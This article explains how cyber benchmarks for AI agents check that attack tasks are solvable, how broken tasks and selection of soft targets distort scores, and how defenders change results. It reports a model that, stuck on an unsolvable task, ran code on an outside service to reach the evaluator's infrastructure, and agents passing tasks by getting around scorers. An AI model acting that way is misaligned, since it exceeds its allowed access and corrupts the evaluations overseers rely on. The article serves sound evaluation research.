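# The solvability requirement in cyber benchmarks and its bias toward soft targets

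## What is a solvable task in a cyber benchmark?

A cyber benchmark is a set of tasks in which an AI agent tries to break into computer systems while a scoring program records whether it succeeds. An agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, issuing commands and acting on the results. AI companies, government institutes and university groups use these benchmarks to estimate what an attacker could do with a model. Before they run an agent against a target, they usually make sure that a way in exists, because otherwise a failure could be the fault of the test. As a result, these tests yield little evidence about networks where nobody knows a way in, which include the best-defended ones. Rani, Milner and colleagues (2026) point out that real attackers work without guaranteed success, whereas existing evaluations of AI agents rely on closed settings with goals fixed in advance and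 a yes-or-no result.

### The parts of a task

Benchmark builders divide up a task in different ways. Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI models, divides each task in its *FrontierCyber* benchmark into an environment, an objective and a configuration. Yan's *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* lists an isolated target, the information that the agent receives, its tools, and a grader. The two lists largely overlap, and five parts are enough to describe almost any task.

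The target is the system under attack. It may be a single program or a network of dozens of machines, and it normally runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps the attack from affecting other systems. The starting position consists of the agent's place on the network, its tools, any passwords it has been given, and any hints about where the weakness lies. The objective specifies the outcome the agent must achieve, such as reading a protected file or gaining administrator rights on a server, but not the method.

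The budget for an attempt may cap the hours, money, commands or tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) it can use. These caps vary widely. Yan reports a limit of 15 steps in the main setting of Cybench, an early benchmark. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, describes tests that allowed 100 million tokens per attempt.

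The last part is the scorer, which decides whether the agent reached the objective. In many tasks it checks for a flag, a secret value that the agent can read only once it has reached the objective. The agent submits the value, and the scorer counts it as a success if it matches the stored original. This lets evaluators accept routes they never thought of. Yan observes that this scoring is also coarse, because an agent that finds a weakness but cannot exploit it gets the same zero as an agent that finds nothing. Some benchmarks therefore give partial credit for intermediate steps.

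All this can fit in a very small file. *Configuration Validation*, part of the manual for Inspect Cyber, AISI's free software for building such tests, gives an example that specifies a sandbox, a flag and a prompt for the agent. The example also includes a second variant of the task with a ready-made solution script. For the solvability check, evaluators run this script to confirm that the task can be solved and that the scorer records the success.

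### Three common formats

The oldest format is the capture-the-flag puzzle, or CTF, which comes from competitions for human hackers. Cybench consists of 40 CTF puzzles from four competitions. Its measure of difficulty is the time the first human team needed to solve each puzzle, which Yan says ranged from 2 minutes to 25 hours. A CTF puzzle has a solution because its author put one there. In *On the Potential of LLMs for Offensive Security*, Missotten, Rimmer and colleagues object that puzzles on popular platforms are overtly vulnerable by design and include explicit hints, which attackers rarely find in working systems.

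Tasks built on known vulnerabilities use real software instead. The builders pick a flaw that somebody has already reported, restore the version of the program that contained it, and have the agent trigger or exploit it. CyberGym has 1,507 such tasks from 188 open-source projects. In its main setting, the agent receives a description of the flaw and the old code, and must produce an input that crashes the program. The scorer runs that input on the code from before and after the repair. The agent succeeds if only the old version crashes, which shows that the input hit the intended flaw. In ExploitGym, the agent also receives an input that triggers the flaw, and must use the flaw to gain control over the machine. Nobody planted these flaws for the test, but selecting them this way has a similar effect, because each one was included after somebody had shown that it works.

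A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines on which an attacker has to carry out many connected steps. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* contrasts such scenarios with "atomic" tasks, each a single problem in one field of security, and notes that a complete operation can take an expert weeks or months. AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a smaller operation, a 32-step attack on a company. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, its network has four subnets (separate sections) and about 20 machines. MHBench, an academic benchmark, has 40 networks of 22 to 50 machines each. Its builders modelled ten of these networks on real incidents, such as the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax.

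Ranges test movement from one computer to the next, which single machines cannot. Missotten and colleagues cite a 2016 industry estimate that attackers spend about 80% of their operating time on this movement. The figure is old and comes from a vendor, so it is better taken as an order-of-magnitude estimate than as a measurement.

*FrontierCyber* differs from all three formats. Irregular has agents attack real phones, databases and network services, without planting flaws in the targets or telling the agents how to get in. An open-path task like this has a fixed, checkable objective, but its builders don't know of an attack path that reaches it.

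### A network of three machines

An attack path is a sequence of steps that leads from the agent's starting position to the objective. Suppose that evaluators build a tiny company network with a web server that faces the internet, a file server for the staff, and a database server that holds customer records. The agent starts on a machine outside the company. It can reach the web server and nothing else, and it has no passwords. The flag sits in one record of the database. The budget is ten million tokens, and the scorer checks whether the agent submits the right string. The builders have left several weaknesses in place, and the path through them runs as follows:

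1. Reconnaissance: the agent examines the web server from outside and works out which software it runs.
2. Initial exploitation: the software has a published flaw that the company never patched, and through it the agent gains the ability to run commands on the web server.
3. Discovery: from its new position the agent can see the file server, which was invisible from outside, and it comes across a staff password in a configuration file.
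4. Lateral movement: the agent uses the password to log in to the file server.
5. Privilege escalation: a careless permission setting lets this ordinary account act as an administrator, who can read the stored login for the database.
6. Action on the objective: the agent logs in to the database, reads the record and submits the flag.

Every step depends on the one before it. If the password in step 3 were missing, the agent would be stuck on the web server, however skilled it was at the later steps. The builders can plan the chain in advance, but they do not know it works until somebody has carried it out on the actual machines.

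### What the builders know about the target

Once an engineer has completed all six steps and read the flag, the network has a verified path. Suppose the company then installs the missing patch, deletes the password from the configuration file and corrects the permission setting. The engineer tries again and fails at step 2, so the network now has no known path.

The engineer has learned only that one route is closed, which doesn't show that the network is secure. The patched web software may have another flaw that nobody has reported, and a forgotten test account may still work. "No known path" describes what people have found so far, so it can stop being true even if nothing on the machines changes.

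Ruling out a path to the flag requires an argument that covers every route, including those nobody has thought of. Such an argument always rests on assumptions. For example, if the company unplugs the database server from the network, no sequence of network commands can reach the flag, provided that no second cable or wireless link exists and no employee carries files across on a memory stick. Such an argument is much harder to construct for networks of realistic size.

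A network with no known path to compromise may still have one, as happened with AISI's range Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the network's design underwent threat modelling and a security review, and that no route to compromise was intentionally planted. OpenAI's older model GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). From those failures alone, AISI could not have told whether a path existed. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that two newer OpenAI models then got in, GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs.

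A configuration error in one of the range's routers gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. This made the network somewhat weaker than designed, so the result is less impressive as an intrusion than it looks from the counts alone. The error hardly matters for the distinction at issue, because the builders did not know about it, and unnoticed errors are an ordinary reason why a network with no known path turns out to have one.

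One successful run moves a task from "no known path" to "verified path", but no number of failed runs can move it to "ruled out". Irregular notes that a patch can make a previously exploitable task impossible, so knowledge about a target applies only to a particular version of it.

### Solvable by whom, and with what?

Even with a verified path, "solvable" can mean several things. Inspect Cyber defines a task as solvable if "an agent taking all the right actions will successfully complete the task". This is solvability in principle. It requires that the right actions exist and that the scorer recognises them, but sets no limit on how hard they are to find. A server protected by a random thirty-character password meets the definition even though no one could guess the password, because an agent that entered it would get in.

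A claim that an expert can solve a task in a given time is stronger and needs evidence about people. Cybench's competition times provide such evidence because human teams solved those puzzles. AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take 20 human hours. Only runs with a particular agent can show whether it can solve the task within a particular budget.

AISI's results from spring 2026 show that a task can be solvable even when a model fails it. In AISI's April evaluation, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that by mid-May, AISI had recorded success in 3 of 10 attempts by a model of that name.

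The time limit alone can change a model's score. Yan reports that Claude Mythos succeeded on 157 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks with a two-hour limit and on 204 with a six-hour limit. On Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra's median solution took 42.6 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A 24-hour limit would therefore have turned at least half of its successes into failures.

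Whether an agent can solve a task also depends on the software around its model. On MHBench, Claude Sonnet 4 captured critical assets in 3 of 40 networks with one framework, and in 37 of 40 with another that translated its high-level plans into exact commands. The model and the networks were the same, so the difference came from the framework. A report that a model "cannot solve" a range therefore has little meaning unless it also gives the tools and the budget.

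If an agent or an expert reaches the objective by legitimate means, the task is solvable in principle. A failure by either does not show that the task is unsolvable. An agent's success also does not show that an expert could solve the task in reasonable time, or vice versa.

### Hardening and active defence

A target can be difficult because it has been hardened or because it is actively defended. Hardening a system means removing known ways in before an attack, by installing patches, tightening the configuration and restricting access. In the three-machine network, the patch and the deleted password are examples of hardening. Active defence takes place during the attack, when people or software notice the intruder and respond. For example, a security team might see the staff account log in from the web server at three in the morning, lock the account and disconnect the machine.

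ExploitGym tested agents with and without the standard defences of modern software, such as randomising a program's memory layout each time it runs so that an attacker cannot rely on fixed addresses. With these defences on, Claude Mythos's successes fell from 157 to 45. The defences are in place before the attack and do not adapt to the intruder during it.

The Last Ones offered little of either kind of protection. AISI acknowledges that its ranges at the time lacked defensive tooling and active defenders, and that the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off security alerts. Zero Energy was considerably harder. Help Net Security reports that it had separate administrative domains for corporate, management and research systems, a dedicated workstation for privileged administration, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and endpoint protection, software that monitors individual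 machines for malicious activity. Endpoint protection belongs partly to both categories, since it can react during an attack. But the range had no security operations team and no incident response by humans or AI, so nobody followed up on what the software detected. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre makes the same distinction in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, cautioning that the results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team.

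What counts as "solvable" depends on whether a target is hardened or actively defended. Hardening can remove an attack path, while active defence often leaves the path in place but forces the agent to reach the flag before a defender cuts it off. An engineer who verifies a path on a network where nobody is responding to attacks has shown that the path exists, but not that an intruder would have time to use it.

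Evaluators can separate the effect of active defenders from that of a hardened target by holding the network constant. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) first ran an attacking agent on networks without defenders, then added AI agents that defended the same infrastructure. It tested several arrangements, including a defender at a chokepoint and a defender on each machine. Because the network stays the same, a fall in the attacker's success rate reflects the defenders' activity.

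## Why do evaluators check that a task can be solved?

An agent that fails a task gets a zero, whether it lacked the skill or the task was impossible. Inspect Cyber therefore calls solvability the most important thing to verify before an evaluation. It warns that without this check, evaluators may blame the agent for faults in the setup. The result is a false negative, where an agent fails a task it could have solved if the setup had worked. In security testing this error is dangerous because it makes a model look safer than it is. A company might then release the model with weaker safeguards than it would have chosen with the correct score.

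Evaluators cannot count on finding these faults in the agent's logs. A crashed server usually produces an error message, but a missing weakness does not. Suppose an automatic update patches the web server in the three-machine network the night before a test. The agent scans the server, tries the published exploit, tries a few others and runs out of tokens. Its log will look much like that of an agent that faced a difficult but solvable target. Somebody who knows the intended path has to try it to notice the fault.

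Inspect Cyber's developers report a similar fault, in which a change in Kali Linux made many evaluations impossible to solve. Kali is a version of Linux that comes with hacking tools and serves as the agent's workstation in Cybench and other benchmarks. The developers do not specify the change or count the evaluations, so the case does not show how common such faults are. They argue that task developers who routinely replayed their solutions would have seen the break earlier, while those who first ran the tasks when a model was due for testing might have had little time to repair them.

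Impossible tasks can also cause trouble outside the test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a model that got stuck on a cyber task that was accidentally unsolvable. The model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure, and set off a security alert.

### How broken tasks distort a score

Suppose a benchmark has 40 tasks, 6 of which are impossible because of setup faults. An agent solves 17 of the 34 working tasks, or 50% of them. The evaluators don't know about the faults, so they divide by 40 and report 42.5%. In general, if a share *b* of the tasks is broken and the agent solves a share *p* of the working ones, the reported score is *p* × (1 − *b*), here 0.5 × 0.85. An agent that solved every working task would score only 85%.

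If every agent faces the same broken tasks, their ranking stays the same. The ranking may change if tasks break between two tests. Suppose an older model solved 20 of 40 working tasks, scoring 50%. Six tasks then break, and a newer model solves 19 of the remaining 34. It solved 56% of the tasks that could be solved, but its reported score, out of all 40, is 47.5%. If the 34 tasks are about as hard on average as the original 40, the evaluators have mistaken an improvement for a decline.

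Broken tasks also make up a growing share of failures as agents improve. The agent that solved 17 tasks failed 23, of which 6 (26%) were broken. An agent that solves 30 fails 10, and the same 6 broken tasks make up 60% of its failures. People cite these last unsolved tasks as evidence of what AI cannot yet do.

Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, examined such a remainder in Terminal-Bench 3, a benchmark of general computing tasks. Out of 639 scored tasks, 125 had no legitimate success by any agent. The audit sorted them as follows:

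| Finding | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The reference solution worked, and the audit found no disqualifying fault | 78 |
| The reference solution itself failed | 14 |
| Infrastructure failures caused at least half of the agents' failures | 8 |
| Agents could pass only by getting around the scorer | 4 |
| The evidence did not establish whether the task was solvable | 21 |

In one of the eight tasks with infrastructure problems, all 18 attempts ended before the agent did any substantive work. In total, 47 of the 125 zeros (38%) were unsuitable as evidence about the agents' abilities. This problem was not visible on the leaderboard, where all 125 tasks scored zero. The share may well differ in cyber benchmarks.

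### The check step by step

For the three-machine network, a solvability check would run like this:

1. An engineer writes a solution script, a program that carries out the whole attack path, from scanning the web server to reading the flag.
2. The engineer adds a solution variant to the task file. It has the same machines and the same flag as the version for agents, but also places the script on the attacking machine.
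3. The evaluators start the solution variant and execute the script. Inspect Cyber has a function that does this without calling an AI model.
4. The software passes the script's output to the scorer that will later judge the agents. Any score below perfect points to a possible fault.
5. The developers repeat the replay whenever the environment changes. They can automate this with continuous integration, a system that reruns a set of tests each time somebody changes the code.

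An engineer who attacked the network by hand and saw the flag might skip step 4, the replay through the scorer. But if the stored flag contains a typo, the scorer will reject every correct answer, and only the replay will reveal the mistake.

Inspect Cyber's developers advise against using privileged knowledge in the script, meaning information that the builders have and the agent does not. A script that just printed the flag would get a perfect score even if the web server had never started. A less obvious mistake would be to write the staff password into the script. The script could then log in to the file server even if the configuration file where agents must find the password were missing, so the check would pass although every agent would fail. A sound script reads the password from the file, as the agent has to.

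Whether knowledge is privileged depends on what the agent receives at the start. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) describes a puzzle in which the agent has to get past a website's login and one-time passwords. The agent receives a copy of the site's source code, which contains the username and password but has a dummy in place of the real flag. A solution script may use the password, because the agent can read it too, but the real flag would be privileged.

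Evaluators need to repeat the check because a task that worked last month can stop working. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) measured how security restrictions affect coding agents on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. The strictest setting limited network access, made most of the file system read-only and removed administrator rights. When the researchers replayed the reference solutions under this setting, 50 still passed. For another 32 tasks, the reference solution failed, but the researchers wrote a new one that complied with the restrictions. The other seven had become impossible because they required something the restrictions forbade.

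A failed replay is therefore a reason to investigate before concluding that the task is impossible. If Davidovich and colleagues had relied on the old solutions alone, they would have judged 32 solvable tasks impossible. Without any replay, they could not have distinguished the seven impossible tasks from solvable ones that the agents failed.

Tasks can also break even when the benchmark's developers change nothing. OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer use, has a section of 46 web-browser tasks that depend on live websites. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that changes to those websites had broken 13 of the tasks, lowering one leading agent's score on the section by 28 percentage points.

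Even in an unchanged environment, a single replay may be misleading because a service's startup time can vary between runs, and it may sometimes start too late. In the Terminal-Bench 3 audit, 53 of the 78 tasks with a working reference solution had only one recorded run of it. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues treat the other 25, which had at least two runs, as a higher-confidence group.

### Scorers that accept too much

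The solvability check is part of a wider standard that Zhu and colleagues call the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which rests on two conditions. Task validity requires that a task be solvable if and only if the agent has the capability under test. Outcome validity requires that a positive result mean the agent succeeded at the task. If both hold, evaluators can infer that an agent that succeeds has the capability and that one that fails lacks it.

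Impossible tasks violate task validity because even capable agents fail them, and so do tasks with shortcuts, because incapable agents can pass them. The checklist recommends using an automatic solver, which is the same idea as a solution script, and investigating odd results from pilot runs. If agents consistently fail easy tasks, those tasks may be impossible, and if they succeed only on difficult ones, there may be a shortcut. Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks and found that seven violated task validity and seven violated outcome validity.

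They also used it to repair their own CVE-Bench, in which agents attack web applications through published vulnerabilities. *CVE-Bench v2.0*, by Zhu, Kellermann and Kang, describes two main changes, both of which removed shortcuts.

In some tasks, the agent has to make a web application send a request to a forbidden server. The old scorer checked only whether the server had received a connection. In pilot runs, an agent based on GPT-4o, a fairly weak model, kept succeeding at a task that should have required it to build a malicious website. The agent was contacting the server directly over the test network. In version 2.0, the server accepts connections only from the web application. The change affected three tasks, and success rates fell by up to 10%.

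The other change concerns time-based SQL injection. The attacker makes a database pause whenever a guess about its contents is right, and infers the data from the delays. The old scorer checked the database log for the pause command, so agents could pass by inserting the command in a part of a query that the database never executed. Now they have to extract data from a particular column. The change affected nine tasks and lowered success rates by up to 32.5%.

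Replaying a correct solution script would not have exposed either shortcut, because the script would have passed before and after both repairs. The solvability check protects only against false failures, so evaluators must also examine how agents got their points to catch false successes. This matters especially in cybersecurity, where the skill being tested is also the skill needed to subvert the test. Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, argue that evaluators should treat the benchmark as a system under attack and keep validating it. In one of their invented examples, an agent writes a faulty testing program that crashes, and the scorer credits the agent with finding a flaw in the target.

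Some of the smaller repairs to CVE-Bench do concern solvability. The web application and the scoring program used to start in an unpredictable order, so results could change from one run to the next. Zhu and colleagues fixed this and adopted more conservative time limits and retry counts. The new version also generates its secrets at the start of each run, in case models have seen the old ones in their training data. A solution script that contains an old secret would now fail, which is another practical reason to keep privileged knowledge out of these scripts.

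### How existing benchmarks establish a path

Human teams had already solved Cybench's puzzles, but that did not guarantee a copy would work. Zhang and colleagues note that many published challenges can't be built or solved, since they may involve many files and servers. They therefore wrote a solution script for every task and verified the scripts through continuous integration. An automated probe also tested whether each task's servers were running and reachable. In 2024, they listed this verification among the benchmark's contributions. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cybench*, a version for Inspect Cyber, lets users replay the solution variant of each challenge that has one.

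The evidence tends to be thinner for cyber ranges. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) presents a two-part benchmark. One part has 110 vulnerabilities in 15 web applications, and the scorer compares the agent's attacks with reference exploits. The builders left out flaws that an outsider could not exploit, such as one that requires knowing private names in the source code. This is stricter than requiring that a task be solvable in principle, because it excludes tasks that only someone with inside knowledge could solve.

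The other part of AgentCyberRange consists of eight networks with 156 machines. In each network, the builders planted a path through three to six machines, and most of the other machines are decoys. The software monitors whether the targets are ready, but Liu and colleagues do not describe replaying any of these paths from start to finish. Each weakness might work on its own while the chain fails, for instance because a password found on one machine no longer opens the next. An agent that completes a path shows that it works, but if every agent gets stuck, we don't know whether the rest of the path works.

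Buyers of commercial ranges depend even more on the builders' word. SpecterOps' sales page, *Cyber Ranges for AI*, advertises scenarios with "known completion paths", based on attacks its staff have carried out for clients. SpecterOps has designed and built ranges for AISI, so its products are used in serious research. An attack that worked at a client's company shows that the technique is realistic, but someone must still test it on the replica. The page does not explain how the company does this.

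An evaluator who rents access to a range may have no way to investigate why a model failed. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* used the PRO Labs of Hack The Box, a training platform for human hackers, which did not let the researchers inspect the machines or collect system logs. This had little effect on the main result in the smaller lab, because Claude Opus 4.5 captured all five flags in 77 minutes, which showed that the lab was solvable. If it had captured none, the researchers would have struggled to tell whether a service was broken or the model lacked the skill.

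### What a successful replay leaves open

A successful replay shows that one path works, but there may be others, including some that the builders never noticed. In tests on AgentCyberRange, agents reported valid vulnerabilities that were missing from the reference list. GPT-5.5 found a previously unknown flaw in ComfyUI, a popular program for AI image generation and similar work, that let an attacker write files outside the intended folder. On the web tasks, an agent gets credit only if it attacks the same web address as the reference exploit. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring may undercount alternative paths, a problem that scoring by flag avoids.

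The replay also doesn't show that the path is realistic. A script works just as well on an absurd network, such as one where the administrator has saved every password in a public folder. Of the 110 web vulnerabilities in AgentCyberRange, 36 are synthetic. For one of them, the builders removed a safety filter from WordPress, software for running websites. Showing whether real companies make comparable mistakes would take evidence from those companies, which replaying a script doesn't provide.

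The replay is also weak evidence that an agent without the builders' knowledge could find the path. Liu and colleagues tested this by giving agents different amounts of information about the same targets. GPT-5.5 found 16.1% of the vulnerabilities on average with only the address of the web application, and 33.0% when it also received the location and type of each one. On the networks, its score rose from 31.7% to 46.3% when it received a map and details of the weaknesses. Much of the difficulty was therefore in the search, which someone writing a solution script can skip. But even with the extra information, the agent failed more often than it succeeded, so not knowing the path was not the only obstacle.

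In one network, the planted path starts at an internal wiki, where the intruder can find a password for the company's code repository. The code there reveals a flaw in another application. Agents broke into the wiki but did not search it systematically for passwords, so they never reached the repository. A script that goes straight to the right page would find the password in seconds.

Finally, a replay is possible only if somebody already knows a path, so requiring every task to pass the check in advance would have excluded Zero Energy from the evaluation.

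## Does requiring a known path favour easier targets?

If builders admit only networks with a verified path, they leave out networks that nobody can break into and networks that would take longer to break into than the builders had. Both groups are likely to consist mostly of well-defended networks. If AI agents struggle with the same networks, the benchmark will contain too many easy targets, and agents will score better on it than they would against typical companies.

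### The selection argument

Suppose the builders draw networks at random from those that companies run, and keep the ones that pass a solvability check. A network passes only if it has an attack path and the builders can find that path with the staff, time and money they have. The check therefore excludes a network whose only path would take a specialist team six months to find, along with the networks that have no path.

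Evaluators can leave out networks with no attack path when measuring how many of the existing paths an agent can find. But to estimate what share of companies an agent could break into, they need to include those networks and count them as failures.

Leaving out networks whose attack path the builders missed distorts the answers to both questions. An agent could in principle have entered these networks, so they belong in both counts. They also tend to be hard for an agent, because much of what stops a human expert (current patches, few accounts, strict permissions) also hinders an agent.

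### An example with invented numbers

In a hypothetical set of 100 company networks, 60 are soft, 30 medium and 10 hard. The table shows what happens to them in the solvability check and then in a test with an agent.

| | Soft | Medium | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks | 60 | 30 | 10 | 100 |
| Share in which builders verify a path | 90% | 40% | 5% | |
| Networks in the benchmark | 54 | 12 | 0.5 | 66.5 |
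| Share that the agent compromises | 80% | 30% | 5% | |
| Agent's successes across all networks | 48 | 9 | 0.5 | 57.5 |
| Agent's successes in the benchmark | 43.2 | 3.6 | 0.025 | 46.8 |

The counts are averages, so half a hard network means one for every two benchmarks of this size. The evaluators divide 46.8 successes by 66.5 networks and report a success rate of about 70%. Across all 100 networks, the agent succeeds in 57.5%. The agent is no better at any type of network inside the benchmark than outside it. The 13-percentage-point gap arises because soft networks make up 60% of the original group and 81% of the benchmark.

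Let *v* be the chance that the builders verify a path in a given network, and *a* the chance that the agent compromises it. If the two outcomes are independent for each network, the reported rate exceeds the true one by Cov(*v*, *a*) / *v̄*, where *v̄* is the average of *v* across all networks. The covariance is positive when the networks that are easier for the builders are also easier for the agent. Here the covariance is 0.086 and *v̄* is 0.665, which gives the 13 points.

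Most of this gap comes from the builders' limited effort. Suppose four of the ten hard networks have no path. Removing just those four would raise the agent's rate from 57.5% to 59.9%. The remaining 10.5 points come from networks that have a path the builders failed to find.

An inflated score errs towards caution because it makes the agent look more dangerous than it is, but the same selection can also hide progress. Suppose a new agent compromises 40% of hard networks instead of 5%, and does no better on the others. Its true success rate rises from 57.5% to 61%, while its benchmark score rises only from 70.4% to 70.7%. Evaluators would probably attribute the change in score to noise, even though the agent has become eight times as successful against the best-defended companies.

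### What the example assumes

The size of the bias depends on the mix of networks, and the 60/30/10 split is made up. With the same success rates for builders and agent, other mixes give very different results:

| Soft / medium / hard | Benchmark score | True rate | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 / 8 / 2 | 78.0% | 74.5% | 3.5 |
| 60 / 30 / 10 | 70.4% | 57.5% | 12.9 |
| 20 / 30 / 50 | 55.8% | 27.5% | 28.3 |

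The bias is small if most networks are soft. It is largest for someone like a banking regulator, whose institutions may resemble the bottom row. The score would then be twice the true rate.

The example also assumes that builders and agents find the same types of network difficult. The bias would disappear if the builders verified a path in the same share of soft, medium and hard networks, because the mix would stay the same, or if the agent were equally good against all three.

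The example also assumes that, among networks of the same type, the agent is equally likely to succeed whether or not the builders found a path. In practice, a medium network where the builders found a path is probably one of the easier ones. At one extreme, the agent succeeds only where the builders did, and its score rises to 86%. At the other, its approach differs so much from that of human experts that as many of its successes as possible are in networks where the builders failed. Its score then falls to 63%, which is still above the true rate because the benchmark contains so many soft networks.

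Many builders construct a network and plant a path in it rather than selecting an existing network, as SpecterOps does when it develops custom scenarios for clients who want to evaluate particular attack paths. The arithmetic above does not apply to such a range, because its builders choose how difficult it will be. Planting a weakness is also much easier than finding one. A programmer can delete a safety check from a large program in a minute, and an expert may need weeks to notice. Builders can therefore plant paths that they could never have found. They are still limited to weaknesses they can think of, and a range full of familiar mistakes will favour agents whose training data covers those mistakes.

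### Other reasons why ranges are easy

Critics often point out that cyber ranges are small and undefended, and that an agent can set off alarms without consequences. These features make a range easier, but they don't result from requiring a known path. AISI's range The Last Ones illustrates this distinction.

In The Last Ones, the agent must steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), it has to combine reconnaissance, exploitation, credential theft, lateral movement and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). The 32 steps fall into nine milestones, and the evaluators score an agent by the milestones it reaches. This scoring requires a known path, because without one the evaluators would have no list of steps to check.

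In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, in 3 of 10 runs. AISI reports that it completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In its seven failed runs, Mythos Preview must have averaged about 18 steps, little more than half of a path that AISI knew existed.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint (a later version of the same model) succeeded in 6 of 10 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The earlier checkpoint had succeeded in 3, but with so few runs, the difference between the checkpoints is weak evidence of improvement by itself. If they were equally good, the newer one would still finish at least this far ahead by chance nearly one time in five. The newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, which the earlier one never did, and this makes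 a real improvement more likely.

The token budget also affects how hard a range looks. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview kept making progress up to the limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expects that it would have got further with more. In a separate analysis of its cyber tests, AISI found that success rates rise roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used per attempt. Each doubling of the budget therefore adds about the same number of percentage points, and going from 10 to 100 million tokens would add a little more than three times that number. AISI also found that about 8% of its shorter, single-skill tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. A tight budget therefore makes agents look weaker than they are, but there is no reason to expect this to cancel out the opposite error from selecting soft targets.

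AISI concluded from the April results that the model could attack at least "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once an attacker had gained access to the network. Because of the missing defences, AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

AISI could fix every shortcoming that the critics list without removing the planted path. If it added 500 machines, hired a security team and ended any run that set off an alarm, the range would still have a path that an engineer had completed beforehand. Dropping the requirement for a known path would not fix those shortcomings. Zero Energy had no planted path, but it was still small and had no team responding to intrusions. A single server with current patches and a strong password may have no known path, even though it is small and nobody is monitoring it.

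Requiring a known path can still favour easier targets indirectly, because a solution script replays reliably only if the network behaves the same way each time. If a defender notices the script and blocks it, the solvability check fails even though the path exists. Builders who want to run the check automatically after every change therefore have a practical reason to leave defenders out.

### Hard targets with a known path

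A difficult target can still have a verified path if somebody pays for the work of finding one. In the example, suppose the builders hire specialists who find a path in nine of the ten hard networks. The benchmark then contains 75 networks, and the agent's score falls from 70% to 63%. The score is still above the true rate of 57.5% because medium networks remain underrepresented. To remove the bias, the specialists would have to work on those as well.

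Strong agents can fail tasks that have known solutions. In AgentCyberRange, GPT-5.5 missed most of the web vulnerabilities, although the builders had a reference exploit for every one. Liu and colleagues report that agents often missed hidden parts of the applications and got different results on repeated runs.

For *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), the American technology and consulting firm Booz Allen asked 18 AI models to find flaws in compiled software without seeing the source code. One target was a small program with a flaw the firm had planted. The other was a large software library in real use, with a genuine flaw that the firm describes as previously unseen. Models of all kinds scored close to the maximum on the planted flaw. On the genuine one, Booz Allen reports that all nine frontier models tested through their providers' interfaces scored zero. One of them examined the right component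 but judged it safe. The firm had to know about the flaw to score the answers, so almost every model failed a task that had a known solution.

The result needs some caution for two reasons. First, Booz Allen also says that Anthropic's most advanced models did identify the genuine flaw, and that Claude Mythos 5 understood it well enough to exploit it. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* notes that the firm does not reconcile this with the nine zeros, and suggests that the zeros refer to the scoring and not to every attempt. Second, eight of the 18 models have a published overall score of zero for finding vulnerabilities, which is hard to reconcile with the claim of near-perfect results on the planted flaw unless that claim covers only some of the models.

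The two targets differed in size as well as in origin. A genuine flaw in a small program might have been easy to find, and a planted flaw in the large library might have been just as hard to find as the real one. The test shows that a task with a known solution can be very difficult, but not how much of the difficulty came from the flaw being genuine.

### Adding defenders to a solvable range

Evaluators can also add defenders to a range with a known path. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* does this with AI agents on both sides. The researchers bring in a defender only after the attacker has made substantial progress alone, so the undefended run also serves as a solvability check.

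Claude Opus 4.6 played the attacker in all the defended tests. Two of the networks came from MHBench, where each run lasted 60 minutes and the researchers counted flags. They tried a defender at a chokepoint, one defender per machine, and a single central defender with administrator rights over the whole network. The other two networks came from CYBER RANGES, a company that supplies exercises to armed forces and governments. On these networks, the researchers counted the machines the attacker fully controlled. The defender had a 30-minute head start, a map of the network and the administrator passwords, while the attacker had to discover the internal network.

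With Claude Opus 4.6 also playing the defender, the results were as follows:

| Network | Without a defender | With AI defenders |
|---|---|---|
| MHBench, 6 machines | 6 of 6 flags | 4 with a chokepoint defender; 0 with a central defender or one per machine |
| MHBench, 30 machines | 20 of 30 flags | 18 to 21 with a chokepoint defender; 0 with a central defender or one per machine |
| Company exercise, about 20 machines | 11 machines in 4 hours 11 minutes | 6 machines in 12 hours 9 minutes |
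| Military exercise, about 15 machines | 16 machines in about 48 hours over five sessions | 0 machines in 6 hours 53 minutes |

The last row has more machines than the original network plan because the attacker also took over some belonging to the exercise's simulated adversary.

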